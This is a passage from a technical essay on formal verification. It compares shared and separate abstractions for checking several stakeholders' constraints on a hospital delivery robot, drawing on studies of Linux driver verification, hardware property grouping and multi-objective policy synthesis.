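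Merging removes more cells when the predicates have similar meanings but are logically independent. The ten departments with separate detectors could all use the predicate "at least one detector reports a person nearby", which would reduce the ten predicates' 1,024 cells to two. Rules that forbid something while a person is nearby would become stricter, though, and one faulty detector could stop the robot for everybody.

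A larger threshold makes some rules weaker. Suppose the ward staff forbid the robot to stand still unless someone is within 2 metres, so that it doesn't block an empty corridor. Raising the threshold to 4 metres would let it stand still with the nearest person 3 metres away, which the original rule forbids, so a proof of the new rule would not prove the old one. If the patients and the ward staff both used 2 metres, no other shared threshold would be safe for both, because raising it would weaken the staff's rule and lowering it would weaken the patients'.

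When a merged rule fails, the parties can go back to the original predicates or change the policy. Starting to brake at 6 metres instead of 5 would make the hospital's robot slower, but its speed would be no more than 2 by the time a person was within 4 metres, so it would obey the stricter rule in the table's second row. Proving this would still require at least one distinction that the 24 cells don't make, because they group the state d = 5, v = 4, which the new policy never reaches, with states that it does reach.

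## Whether one shared run costs less than many separate runs

The number of cells doesn't determine which approach takes less computation, because a verifier that refines as it goes builds only some of the shared model's cells, and separate runs repeat work. Two experiments from 2016 measured the difference on Linux kernel modules, such as device drivers. *Checking Several Requirements at Once by CEGAR* (Mordan and Mutilin) used 17 rules, and *On-the-Fly Decomposition of Specifications in Software Model Checking* (Apel, Beyer and colleagues) used 14.

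The rules govern how a module may use the rest of the kernel. One forbids acquiring the same lock twice, and another requires a module to release certain USB resources that it has allocated. Both studies used the verifier CPAchecker, which starts with a coarse abstraction and adds predicates when it needs them to rule out a false alarm. A shared run therefore checks all the rules in one search and collects predicates for any of them. Neither study built the full common refinement of every rule's terms.

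### A time limit for each rule

An ordinary refinement loop that checks several rules at once stops at the first real violation, so the other rules get no verdict. If one rule is too hard to check, the run ends without a verdict on any of them. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) describes a similar problem in another kind of verifier, where one large formula is faster to solve than several small ones, but a counterexample to it reveals only one violation.

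Mordan and Mutilin's verifier continues after a violation and allows each rule 900 seconds. Some of the time it spends serves several rules at once, so it needs a way to assign that time. Whenever it finds a path to an error, real or spurious, it counts all the time since the previous such path against the rule that the new path violates, and records any new predicates under that rule. If a search of the hospital's robot ran for 40 seconds and then raised a false alarm about the drawer, the verifier would count all 40 seconds against the pharmacy's rule, even if most of the search had been about people and speeds.

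When a rule uses up its time, the verifier marks it "unknown", stops checking it, removes its predicates and continues with the other rules. It also drops a rule after any single stretch of 100 seconds. If it finds no new path within 20 seconds of dropping a rule, it starts a fresh run with the remaining rules.

The main test covered 6,021 verification tasks, each prepared from a kernel module, and so 102,357 combinations of task and rule.

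| | Separate runs | Shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule proved | 98,651 | 96,654 |
| Violation found | 623 | 624 |
| Unknown | 3,083 | 5,079 |
| Time | 960 h | 200 h |

The shared run was almost five times faster, but the proportion of unknown verdicts rose from 3% to 5%. The shared run lost 2,217 verdicts that the separate runs had reached and gained 221 that they hadn't. No verdict changed from "proved" to "violated" or vice versa. About 92% of the tasks needed only one shared run, and the average task took 1.4 runs instead of 17.

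The shared run narrowly missed some violations that separate runs found. On one module, a separate run found a violation after about 830 seconds, while the shared run reached the 900-second limit for that rule first. Sharing helped on the file-system module gfs2, where the shared run found four violations in 700 to 800 seconds each. Separate runs would have needed 1,400 to 1,500 seconds, well over their limit.

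Mordan and Mutilin also compared ways of removing a dropped rule's predicates. The verifier can subtract only that rule's predicates or clear the predicates of every rule. It can do either in every abstract state found so far, or only in the states it has yet to explore. The table gives results for 1,000 tasks that each violated at least one rule.

| What the verifier removes | Time | Violations found | Runs per task |
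|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 h | 543 | 2.1 |
| The rule's predicates, in unexplored states | 118 h | 610 | 2.0 |
| The rule's predicates, in every state | 122 h | 590 | 2.0 |
| All predicates, in unexplored states | 127 h | 599 | 1.6 |
| All predicates, in every state | 120 h | 605 | 1.5 |
| (Separate runs) | 389 h | 604 | 17 |

Keeping a dropped rule's predicates was the worst choice because it took the longest and missed about a tenth of the violations. The other four methods differ much less. Subtracting predicates from every state is slow because there can be millions of states, though usually only a few are waiting to be explored. Clearing everything also discards predicates that other rules still need, so the verifier has to find them again. Subtraction can do the same on a smaller scale. In the hospital, dropping the pharmacy's rule could remove the threshold d ≤ 4, which one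 of the patients' proofs relied on.

### Splitting the rule set automatically

Apel and colleagues first tested a shared run without splitting. They chose 250 modules at random from those to which at least two of their 14 rules applied. The separate runs had a limit of 15 minutes per rule, and the shared run had the same total limit, 3.5 hours, for all 14 rules.

The shared run was faster on 80% of the modules, with an average speedup of 5.2. Yet it took 97 hours in total, compared with 53 for the separate runs, and lost 5.6% of the results. The average speedup gives every module equal weight, whereas the total depends mostly on the slow ones. The shared run timed out on 14 modules without producing a result, and these timeouts took 49 of its 97 hours. On the 51 modules where separate runs did better, the shared run took 94 hours and the separate runs took 36. On the other 199, the shared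 run took about 3 hours and the separate runs took 17.

The kind of module isn't known in advance, so Apel and colleagues had the verifier start with all the rules together and split them if the search required too much computation. In their simplest strategy, the verifier spends 15 minutes on the whole set and then checks the remaining rules one at a time. A variant also sets aside any rule that has caused at least ten refinements and at least twice as many as any other rule.

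Another strategy takes account of which rules apply to the module. After the first 15 minutes, the verifier again checks together the rules that haven't yet matched any operation in the module, to confirm that they are irrelevant. It then checks the relevant rules that are still unsettled, one at a time. The last strategy in the table follows the same steps and adds the limit on refinements.

| Strategy | Groups of rules checked | Time | Results lost |
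|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule separately | 3,500 | 53 h | – |
| All rules together | 250 | 97 h | 5.6% |
| Together, then one at a time | 790 | 53 h | 0.49% |
| The same, with a limit on refinements | 724 | 56 h | 0.37% |
| Together, then according to relevance | 403 | 33 h | 0.49% |
| According to relevance, with a limit on refinements | 453 | 33 h | 0.46% |

All four splitting strategies recovered most of the lost results, but only the two that used relevance took less total time than separate runs. Apel and colleagues then ran the last strategy on 4,336 modules. It reduced the total time, including preparation, from 400 hours to 130 and lost 112 results.

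### Three easy rules that are hard together

A shared run can go very badly, as it did with one driver for a family of Siemens Gigaset devices. Apel and colleagues tried every combination of five rules on this driver, and three of the rules cause most of the problems. Rule 132a requires the driver to release every USB device it acquires, and 68a requires it to release the USB resources mentioned earlier. Rule 43a restricts how it may allocate memory while it holds a certain kind of lock.

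| Rules in the run | Time | Refinements |
|---|---|---|
| 132a | 110 s | 75 |
| 43a | 18 s | 5 |
| 68a | 25 s | 5 |
| 132a and 43a | 180 s | 100 |
| 132a and 68a | 230 s | 65 |
| 43a and 68a | 48 s | 23 |
| All three | 3,200 s | 113 |

Verifying the three rules separately takes 153 seconds and 85 refinements in total. Verifying them together takes 21 times as long but only a third more refinements. Rules 132a and 68a together require fewer refinements than 132a alone, but they take twice as long.

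So the verifier needed the extra time because each round of refinement took far longer, not because there were many more false alarms. Apel and colleagues suggest that when several rules concern the same part of a program, the number of abstract states there can grow very rapidly. This fits the way independent predicates multiply cells, but the published figures don't include the cell or predicate counts needed to confirm it.

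Adding a fourth rule, 134a, makes the run exceed its limit of an hour and a half, although 134a takes only 15 seconds by itself. Checking all five rules together also times out and gives no answer. For this driver, the best split that Apel and colleagues describe checks 132a and 43a separately and the other three together. It takes 153 seconds, 21 less than the 174 needed for five separate runs.

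### How much of the saving comes from sharing

Separate runs waste time by preparing the same program again for every rule and by exploring the same behaviour again. Only the repeated exploration is a reason to use a shared abstraction.

A later experiment by the same group can distinguish the two. *Further Development of Methods for Verifying Several Properties at once* (Mordan, 2016) reports results for 30 rules on 4,044 tasks. The table converts the splitting tool's CPU times into hours.

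| Method | Preparation | Solving | Total | Results lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate run for each rule | 733 h | 968 h | 1,701 h | – |
| One run, rules checked one at a time | 47 h | 971 h | 1,018 h | 1.07% |
| One run, all rules together | 47 h | 1,743 h | 1,790 h | 7.03% |
| One run, with automatic splitting | 47 h | 377 h | 424 h | 0.54% |

More than half of the time saved comes from preparing each program only once, which the verifier can do while still checking each rule on a separate abstraction. Automatic splitting also cuts the solving time by about 60%. But checking all the rules together without splitting nearly doubles the solving time, which adds more time than the single preparation saves.

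Much of the speed of the tool with a time limit for each rule also comes from stopping early. With the main test's early exits, it solved the 30-rule tasks 2.95 times as fast as separate runs. When Mordan let each stretch last 450 seconds and removed a special limit on the first one, the speedup fell to 1.2. With only the total limit of 900 seconds per rule, the shared run was slightly slower than separate runs.

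Giving up early lost few results. Runs with the longer limit of 450 seconds took about two and a half times as long and reached only 227 more verdicts, out of nearly 118,000. But the separate runs always had the full 900 seconds. They might also have been much faster if they had given up early on difficult rules, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of sharing.

As the number of rules rose from five to 30, the speedup in solving time fell from 4.0 to 3.0 for the tool with time limits and rose from 1.7 to 2.9 for the splitting tool. When Mordan broke the 30 rules into 88 narrower checks, for example by separating "never lock twice" from "never unlock twice", the speedup was 5.4 with time limits and 2.7 with splitting. The extra checks add little vocabulary, because both halves of a locking rule depend on whether the lock is held. The 88-check result deserves less weight, though,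 because both tools reported nearly twice as many violations as the separate runs did, and Mordan doesn't explain why in the slides.

In the talk *Combinations of Methods for Efficient Software Model Checking* (2017), Mordan repeated the 30-rule comparison and got similar figures. Time limits made solving 3.0 times as fast and lost 1.4% of the results, while splitting made it 2.8 times as fast and lost 0.5%. Mordan also tested what happens when the software changes. For each module, the verifier stored the predicates it had found and which of the two tools had worked better, then reused both on the next version of Linux. This made solving 5.2 times as fast as separate runs that started from nothing. It suggests that the hospital could reuse its predicates after a policy change, though the verifier would have to check the proofs again. But separate runs could keep their predicates too, so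 this advantage isn't specific to sharing.

### Why stakeholders' constraints may behave differently

The Linux results depend heavily on rules that don't apply to the modules being checked. Of the 4,336 modules that Apel and colleagues checked, only 1,989 had any relevant rule, and only 1,059 had two or more. In the sample of 250 modules, which they chose so that at least two rules applied to each, an average of 2.6 of the 14 rules applied. They point out that adding irrelevant rules can artificially increase the speedup. A separate run for an irrelevant rule still has to explore the module, whereas a shared run can include the rule with almost no extra work.

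Stakeholders would rarely bring a constraint unrelated to the system. The patients, the pharmacy and the facilities department all have rules that apply to the robot on every round. The Gigaset driver, which has several rules active at once, may therefore be a better guide to their situation than the averages.

The rules are also unusually alike. They come from one project, Linux Driver Verification, and concern one programming interface. Many require a module to release whatever it acquires. The predicates needed for one rule may well help with another, or at least refer to the same few operations. The hospital's parties share an interest in distance, but the battery and the drawer have little to do with each other.

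The two 2016 studies are also not fully independent. Mordan and Mutilin worked on both, both used CPAchecker, and Mordan also worked on the later repetitions. There is good evidence in this setting that a shared run needs some way to drop or separate difficult rules, but the exact speedups may not carry over to other verifiers or other kinds of constraint.

### Separate proofs that assume the other constraints

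Evidence from hardware comes from different teams and tools. *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* (Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues, 2017) keeps the proofs separate but lets each one assume that all the other constraints hold. This is sound, though it looks circular. If any constraint can fail, there is a first step at which one does. All the assumptions are true before that step, so the separate proof of that constraint can't have succeeded. Therefore, if every separate proof succeeds, no constraint can fail.

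Suppose the porters forbid the robot from moving at full speed (v = 4) within 3 metres of anyone. This rule forbids the state d = 3, v = 4, which caused the false alarm in the patients' four-cell model. A proof that assumes the porters' rule can ignore every step out of that state, so the false alarm disappears and the patients don't need to add any cells. The porters can prove their rule easily because the policy starts braking at 5 metres.

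However, the certificates are no longer independent. If the porters' proof fails, the patients know only that their constraint can't be the first to break, and it might still break later. If the porters withdraw their rule, the patients need a new proof. An auditor checking the patients' certificate therefore also has to know which other constraints it assumes and whether each has been proved.

Goldberg and colleagues compared this method of separate proofs with a joint proof of all the constraints, using circuits from the 2012 and 2013 verification competitions. The joint proof did badly on some circuits with thousands of constraints. On one, it settled none of the first 100 in ten hours, while separate proofs settled 97 in 53 minutes. On another, it handled the first 200 in 18 minutes, but with the first 500 it left 100 unsettled after ten hours, while separate proofs left three unsettled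 after about two hours. The joint proof did better on a third circuit, where it settled 500 constraints in 12 minutes, while separate proofs took 54 minutes and left one unsettled.

Goldberg and colleagues point out that each constraint may depend on only a few variables and be easy to prove, but if the constraints depend on different variables, their combination depends on a great many. This reasoning applies directly to parties with different concerns.

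Separate proofs did best on circuits that violated some of their constraints. On one circuit with 33 constraints, they took 22 seconds, while the joint proof was unfinished after ten hours. But the two methods don't check quite the same thing. The separate proofs found two constraints that could be the first to fail and showed that the other 31 could not be. The joint proof found ten that failed at some point. An engineer looking for the fault may prefer the shorter list, but a stakeholder whose constraint is among the 31 still doesn't know whether it holds.

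On eight circuits that obeyed all their constraints, the joint proof was faster on four and the separate proofs were faster on the other four. The joint proof did slightly better overall because the separate proofs left three constraints unsettled on two of the circuits. When Goldberg and colleagues changed the order of the constraints, the separate proofs settled these too, in about the same time as the joint proof.

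On these correct circuits, reusing earlier results helped more than assuming the other constraints. The proof method, called IC3, adds facts to a constraint until every step preserves the combination, much as v ≤ max(1, d − 1) completes the patients' proof. Later proofs can start from facts that earlier ones established. On a circuit with 630 constraints, separate proofs took 1.9 hours with this reuse, but without it 505 constraints were still unsettled after ten hours. Reuse gave worse results on only one of the eight circuits, which had just five constraints. Separate proofs may therefore get much of the benefit of a shared model if they keep a common list of proved facts.

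### Grouping constraints that use the same variables

A verifier can also group similar constraints before it starts. *Boosting Verification Scalability via Structural Grouping and Semantic Partitioning of Properties* (Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2019) groups constraints by their cones of influence, the sets of variables that can affect them. It defines the affinity of two constraints as 1 minus the fraction of the circuit's variables that appear in one cone but not the other. In most of the paper's tests, constraints needed an affinity of about 0.9 to share a group.

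Counting distance, speed, battery and drawer as one variable each, the hospital's original constraints have these affinities:

| Pair | Variables in only one cone | Affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and facilities | battery | 0.75 |
| Patients and pharmacy | speed, drawer | 0.50 |
| Pharmacy and facilities | speed, battery, drawer | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.9, all three would stay separate. But the formula treats two constraints as agreeing on any variable that neither uses. If the hospital's world model had 100 variables, the patients and the pharmacy would have an affinity of 0.98 and the verifier would group them, although their constraints would be no more alike than before. The hospital could instead divide by the number of variables in either cone, so the size of the rest of the model wouldn't affect the score.

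Dureja and colleagues tested their method on 48 circuits with more than 100 constraints each. Checking constraints in groups was a median of 4.3 times as fast as checking them one by one and 3.5 times as fast as checking them all together. Checking them all together was fastest on five circuits they list, where nearly all the constraints had the same outcome and one method could settle them quickly.

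For comparison, they also checked groups of dissimilar constraints using localization, which leaves variables unconstrained when a proof doesn't need them. This was often slower than checking the constraints one by one. A variable that one constraint needs has to stay in the model for the whole group, so the other constraints lose part of the benefit of abstraction. Dureja and colleagues describe the overhead as exponential for grouping unlike constraints but only linear for separating similar ones, and they recommend separating when in doubt. This is the most relevant finding among these studies for stakeholders with different concerns, although the constraints come from circuits.

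The same pattern appeared in industrial designs that monitor a chip's internal signals. One design had 9,371 constraints, which took 52.7 hours to check one by one and 11.9 hours to check in 1,027 groups. Checking all the constraints in such a design together was "completely intractable".

*MPBMC* (Guha Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn which constraints to verify together, using a neural network to compare what the relevant parts of a circuit compute instead of only which variables they contain. The verifier searches for violations up to a growing number of steps, so success is measured by how many steps it can cover in a given time. On ten circuits, the average gain over separate runs ranged from 14% to 430%. But these averages include only constraints that did better in a group, and a group of ten received ten times as long as a single constraint, so they don't show how much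 time grouping saves overall. On one circuit, a randomly chosen group made the solver learn more intermediate facts than the most demanding constraint did alone, which can make a shared run much slower than separate ones.

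## Which questions need every party's terms in one model

The driver and circuit experiments compared shared and separate runs on questions that either could answer, so the choice affected only running time and the number of lost verdicts. Separate abstractions may be unable to answer other questions, however long the verifier runs. They are enough when a fixed policy must satisfy each of several constraints on all behaviours, because each constraint's proof covers every behaviour. They can fail when the task is to compare the parties, add up their risks, or find a policy that has not yet been chosen.

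| Question about the robot | Can separate abstractions answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does this policy obey every party's constraint on all behaviours? | Yes |
| Do two parties always wait about equally long? | Only if separate limits on each wait imply it |
| Do two parties have the same chance of a prompt delivery? | Yes, if each model gives an exact probability and the world model leaves no choices open |
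| How likely is it that any constraint fails? | Usually only within bounds |
| Is there a policy that satisfies everybody? | Only if the task splits into independent parts |

### Comparing the parties

Suppose the robot serves two wards, East and West, and the hospital requires that their waits on any one day differ by at most 5 minutes. A busy lift delays both wards equally. East waits between 5 and 30 minutes, and West always waits 2 minutes longer than East, so the robot obeys the rule. But East's own abstraction gives only the range of 5 to 30 minutes, and West's gives only 7 to 32, which would allow a difference of 27 minutes.

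Neither range can be narrowed, because both are exact. The proof needs either one model that contains both waits or two models that each express one ward's wait in terms of the lift's delay. Separate ranges would be enough if they were narrow enough. For example, if both wards always waited between 5 and 9 minutes, their waits could never differ by more than 4 minutes.

Comparing probabilities can be easier. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, study constraints that relate the probabilities of different events. They point out that once a policy fixes every choice in the model, a verifier can compute each probability independently. So it could compute East's chance of a delivery within 10 minutes on one abstraction and West's on another, then compare them. If the abstractions give only ranges, say 0.90 to 0.93 for East and 0.91 to 0.95 for West,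 the verifier can prove that the chances differ by at most 0.05 but not that they are equal.

This stops working if the world model leaves people's behaviour open. Suppose each ward's chance is 0.95 when visitors keep the corridors clear and 0.60 when they crowd them. The two wards' chances are equal whatever the visitors do. But analysing the wards separately gives a range of 0.60 to 0.95 for each, which allows a difference of up to 0.35, because the visitors can crowd the corridors in one analysis and keep them clear in the other.

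To compare probabilities under the same choices, Gerlach and colleagues' algorithm records which events have already happened. With m probabilities in the constraint, this can multiply the size of the model by up to 2ᵐ. The growth does not occur if, for example, the model stays in the same state once one of the events happens, or if each probability may come from different choices. Allowing different choices makes it possible to compute each worst case separately, but this answers a stricter question than the one the wards asked.

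A constraint about many parties may still need only two parties' terms at a time. In one of Gerlach and colleagues' examples, processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge into one. The usual check is whether a single token eventually remains. A faulty version in which one process never gives up its token also passes this check, although that process ends up keeping the token for good. The fairness constraint therefore requires each process to be as likely as its neighbour to hold a token again and again. Equality among ten wards would take nine such pairwise comparisons. But if the hospital accepted a difference of 0.01 between neighbouring wards, the first and last could differ by 0.09.

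Some constraints compare two runs step by step, such as a rule that the robot must move the same way whichever patient ordered the medicine. Checking these generally requires two copies of the model side by side, so the robot's 1,000 states would become a million pairs before any abstraction.

### The chance that anything fails

A regulator may want to know how likely it is that the robot breaks any party's constraint. Suppose the policy is fixed, the model leaves no other choices open, and the separate analyses give a probability of 0.01 for the patients' constraint and 0.02 for the pharmacy's. The chance of at least one failure is

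P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

where A and B are the two failures. The separate models don't give the last term, which is the chance that both constraints fail on the same run. It lies between 0 and 0.01, so the answer lies between 0.02 and 0.03.

The sum is often good enough. If the regulator's limit is 0.05, a sum of 0.03 proves that the robot meets it. With m parties, the sum is at most m times the true probability, because the true probability can't be smaller than the largest of the m terms. If ten parties each have a risk of 0.01, the true probability is between 0.01 and 0.10.

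If the model contains an adversary or leaves some behaviour open, the sum can also be too high when the failures never overlap. Suppose a visitor can block one of two corridors. Blocking the first harms only party A and blocking the second harms only party B, each with probability 0.1. The separate worst cases add up to 0.2. But the visitor can't block both corridors, so the true worst case is 0.1, even if the visitor chooses between them at random.

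The sum is still a sound upper bound, but a regulator who relied on it would reject a robot that meets a limit of 0.15. The error can grow with the number of parties. If the visitor could harm any one of ten parties in this way, the separate worst cases would add up to 1, a bound that any probability satisfies, while the true worst case would still be 0.1.

Abstraction can introduce such choices even when the world model has none. Suppose the robot always reaches a junction with its battery at level 6. It goes east if the battery is above 5 and west otherwise. It bumps into a patient with probability 0.1 in the east corridor, and would lose some medicine with probability 0.1 in the west corridor. The real robot always goes east, so the total risk is 0.1.

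Now suppose the patients' and the pharmacy's abstractions both merge all battery levels. Neither abstraction determines which way the robot will turn, so both must allow either corridor. The worst case is 0.1 in the patients' model, where the robot goes east, and 0.1 in the pharmacy's, where it goes west, so the sum is again 0.2. A joint model gives 0.1 even if it also merges the battery levels, because the robot can take only one corridor. The pharmacy could also fix the problem on its own by adding the predicate b > 5, which shows that the robot never goes west.

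Many abstractions of probabilistic systems contain choices of this kind. In the abstraction from *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025), each step leads with a fixed probability to a cluster of states, and the model then allows any state in the cluster. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) warns that mixing the choices added by abstraction with those in the original model gives very loose bounds, and Storm keeps the two kinds separate. Keeping them separate improves each party's bounds, but two separate runs can still settle the same added choice in opposite ways.

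### Searching for a policy

For a fixed policy, "every behaviour satisfies A and B" means the same as "every behaviour satisfies A, and every behaviour satisfies B". But if the hospital wants a verifier to find a policy, finding one that satisfies A and another that satisfies B is not enough, because there may be no single policy that satisfies both. The probabilistic model checker PRISM has a separate type of query for this. Its *Multi-objective properties* page explains that an ordinary query covers all policies, while a multi-objective query checks whether a single policy can meet several limits at once.

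Suppose the cleaners forbid the robot to stand still within 4 metres of anybody, because it gets in their way. A search on the patients' abstraction might return the policy "stop whenever someone is within 5 metres", and a search on the cleaners' might return "always drive at full speed". Each policy satisfies its own party, but when a person is 2 metres away, one sets the speed to 0 and the other to 4, so the robot can't follow both. The parties' demands are still compatible, because the robot's original policy satisfies both by slowing to speed 1 and continuing to move.

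The verifier can leave more actions available by working out which ones each constraint rules out, instead of choosing a single action. Control engineers call the result a supervisor. At 2 metres, the patients' supervisor would forbid speeds of 3 and above, and the cleaners' would forbid 0, which leaves speeds 1 and 2. But supervisors can also conflict. If the patients forbade all movement within 2 metres, the two together would leave the robot no permitted speed.

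*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes the usual remedy, in which the engineer computes one supervisor per requirement and then checks whether the supervisors can block the system when they act together. If they can, the engineer adds a coordinator that prevents it. Computing the supervisors separately saves work, but the check still concerns all of them at once.

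When the parties can't all have what they want, they may ask which of their goals a single policy could achieve together. Ten goals have 1,024 subsets, each of which would need its own search. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead searches one model that tracks progress towards every goal, and finds for each state which sets of goals the system can guarantee. The method uses the fact that a policy that achieves a set of goals also achieves every subset of it. It was up to a hundred times as fast as trying the subsets one by one. However, the model's state space combines the states needed to track each goal, so its size can multiply with every goal added.

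### Trade-offs and bargaining

With probabilities, a policy can satisfy each party to some degree. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one party without doing worse for another, and the results of all such policies form a trade-off curve. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example with two goals and three possible actions:

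| Action | Chance of reaching goal 1 | Chance of reaching goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Searching separately for each goal would give 0.6 for goal 1 and 0.8 for goal 2, a total of 1.4. But the best total any policy achieves is 1.0, with a₃. A policy can also choose between actions at random, which gives the points on the straight lines between those actions' points.

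The separate results don't determine a fair compromise either. Bargaining theory studies how to find one, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats a bargaining problem as a multi-objective problem with a reference point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. If the reference point is 0 for both parties, the Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, is a₃, and each party gets 0.5. Another solution gives each party the same fraction of its own best result by using a₃ about 83% of the time and a₂ otherwise. The parties then get about 0.41 and 0.55, which is 69% of their best results of 0.6 and 0.8.

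If a₃ were not available, the separate searches would still return 0.6 and 0.8, but under both solutions the policy would choose a₁ and a₂ equally often, and the parties would get only 0.3 and 0.4. Finding the bargaining solutions that ARIA's 2024 call sought would therefore require knowing what each policy does for all the parties at once.

Voting over policies also requires every party's terms in one model. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to people who want different things but share one Markov decision process. The method describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the voters need a common list of states and actions.

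Disagreement about how the world works makes the search even harder. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if the parties agree on the transition probabilities, policies that depend only on the current state can reach every point on the trade-off curve. If they disagree, the policy may have to depend on the whole history, and even finding the policy with the best weighted total may be infeasible.

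Given a common model, the search need not be the bottleneck. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate the trade-off curve in time polynomial in the model's size and in the accuracy required. The exact curve can have far more corners than the model has states. However, the model's size may already be exponential in the number of predicates.

Researchers have therefore combined multi-objective search with abstraction, and the two methods described here each use one abstraction for all the objectives. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, use models in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a range, a common way to abstract large or continuous systems. Their policy must meet all its targets at once, whichever probabilities an adversary picks from the ranges. They prove that this problem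 is PSPACE-hard, which makes an efficient method for every case unlikely, so they approximate the trade-off curve. Haesaert, Nilsson and Soudjani, in *Formal Multi-Objective Synthesis of Continuous-State MDPs*, solve for all the objectives on one finite approximation, then translate the policy back to the continuous system.

The abstraction must be fine enough to express the policies that the parties want to compare. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves that, for long-run average costs, the policies at neighbouring corners of the trade-off surface choose different actions in exactly one state. If an abstract model groups that state with others in one cell, a policy that chooses one action per cell can't change the action in that state alone, so a coarse model can leave out some of the compromises.

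Splitting the world model by location makes the individual calculations smaller, but each part must still contain whatever terms the parties' objectives use there. A verifier that analyses each floor of the hospital separately can't know in advance which exit from a floor is best for the rest of the journey. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) therefore approximates a trade-off curve between the exits of each part.

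### When the search can be split

A policy search does split if each party's constraint concerns different decisions. Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing, in *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*, give a precise criterion for controllers that read inputs from the environment and set outputs. Two parts of a specification can go to separate searches if they meet two conditions:

- The parts have no output in common, though they may share inputs.
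- Together they are equivalent to the whole specification. Any behaviour that satisfies both parts satisfies the whole, and vice versa.

A controller for the whole specification then exists exactly when a controller exists for each part. Each output belongs to only one part, so the separate controllers can't set the same output to different values. Conversely, if the environment can defeat every controller for one part, no controller can satisfy the whole specification.

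In the hospital, the policy sets the speed and the drawer lock, while people determine the distance. The patients' and the pharmacy's constraints share only the distance, which is an input, so the hospital can search for a speed policy and a drawer policy separately. The cleaners' constraint also concerns speed, so it has to go in the same search as the patients'. The insurer's rule would link speed and the drawer lock, so all four constraints would then have to go into one search.

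The split also depends on the world model. In the robot's model, people move the same way regardless of the robot's speed. If driving faster brought the robot closer to people, the distance would no longer be a pure input, and the drawer policy might depend on the speed policy.

Whether a task can be split also depends on whether its constraints are joined by "and" or "or". Finkbeiner and colleagues consider a controller with two inputs and two outputs that must always make output 2 match input 1 and output 1 match input 2. This splits into two tasks, one for each output. If "and" becomes "or", it doesn't split, because either output may take any value as long as the other matches its assigned input, so neither output has to obey a rule on its own.

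To find splits quickly, their algorithm rewrites the specification as a list of requirements joined by "and", links any two outputs that occur in the same requirement, and gives each connected group its own search. They tested it on 346 benchmarks from a synthesis competition, of which 207 had more than one output. The algorithm took less than 26 milliseconds on each benchmark and split 39 of them. On those 39, the synthesis tool BoSy solved nine more than it had without splitting, and a second tool, Strix, solved five more. The table gives some of the times in seconds, adding together the searches for all parts. The time limit was one hour.

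| Benchmark | Parts | BoSy, whole | BoSy, split | Strix, whole | Strix, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpitboard | 8 | 1,526 | 2.1 | 11 | 8.2 |
| Radarboard | 11 | timeout | 3.0 | 127 | 11 |
| Gamelogic | 4 | timeout | timeout | 1,062 | 25 |
| Generalized buffer 3 | 2 | timeout | 27 | timeout | 320 |
| Shift 8 | 8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

No tool in the 2020 competition solved the third buffer benchmark within an hour. On small tasks such as the last one, splitting took more time than it saved.

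Most of the benchmarks did not split. A slower, more exact method found splits in 43 and proved that 90 of the 207 candidates had none. A question about a decision that all the stakeholders want a say in, such as how fast the robot drives, probably won't split either.

### Keeping the joint model small

The model for a joint question needs only the predicates in the question and any others that the proof requires. If the hospital wants to compare the patients' and the pharmacy's risks, the model can omit the facilities department's predicates. The other four predicates give three distance bands, two speed bands and two drawer positions, which make 12 cells instead of 36. The facilities department can keep a separate abstraction for its own constraint.

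Some joint questions need fewer distinctions than the parties' separate constraints do. To find the chance that any constraint fails, the verifier can treat "some constraint has failed" as a single predicate and merge all the states in which it is true, so the model doesn't have to record whom the robot harmed. For the two wards, one predicate for whether West waits 2 minutes longer than East replaces a detailed record of both waits.

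Refinement can find the remaining predicates, even before a policy has been chosen. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) extends the refinement loop to Markov decision processes and to games against an adversary. An abstraction that is too coarse may hide every successful policy, so the method adds distinctions as the search needs them. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) applies refinement to groups of possible policies. For each group, it checks whether all, some or none of the policies satisfy each probability constraint. If the best policy it finds makes inconsistent choices, it splits the group to rule out that inconsistency.

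Exact answers tend to need more predicates than bounds do. For the robot that also brakes when its battery is low, letting the battery level take any value, as in localization reduction, can still give an upper limit on the patients' and the pharmacy's combined risk. The exact risk depends on how often the robot actually brakes, so the model must include the battery level even though neither party mentioned it.

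## How far the methods reach for learned policies and probabilistic world models

The robot's speed rule has two cases, so anyone can see where it brakes. Many AI systems instead learn their policy by trial and error, usually as a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights where the system will brake. World models can also be learned, and many contain probabilities. These features make an abstraction harder to build and change how much work an extra predicate adds.

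### Asking the network about each step

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced a method for such policies called policy predicate abstraction. It includes a step from one cell to another only if the first cell contains a state where the network chooses an action that can lead to the second. Suppose a network controls the robot's speed by choosing "brake" or "accelerate". To test for an accelerating step between two cells, the SMT solver searches for a single state in the first cell where the network chooses "accelerate" and accelerating can lead to the second.

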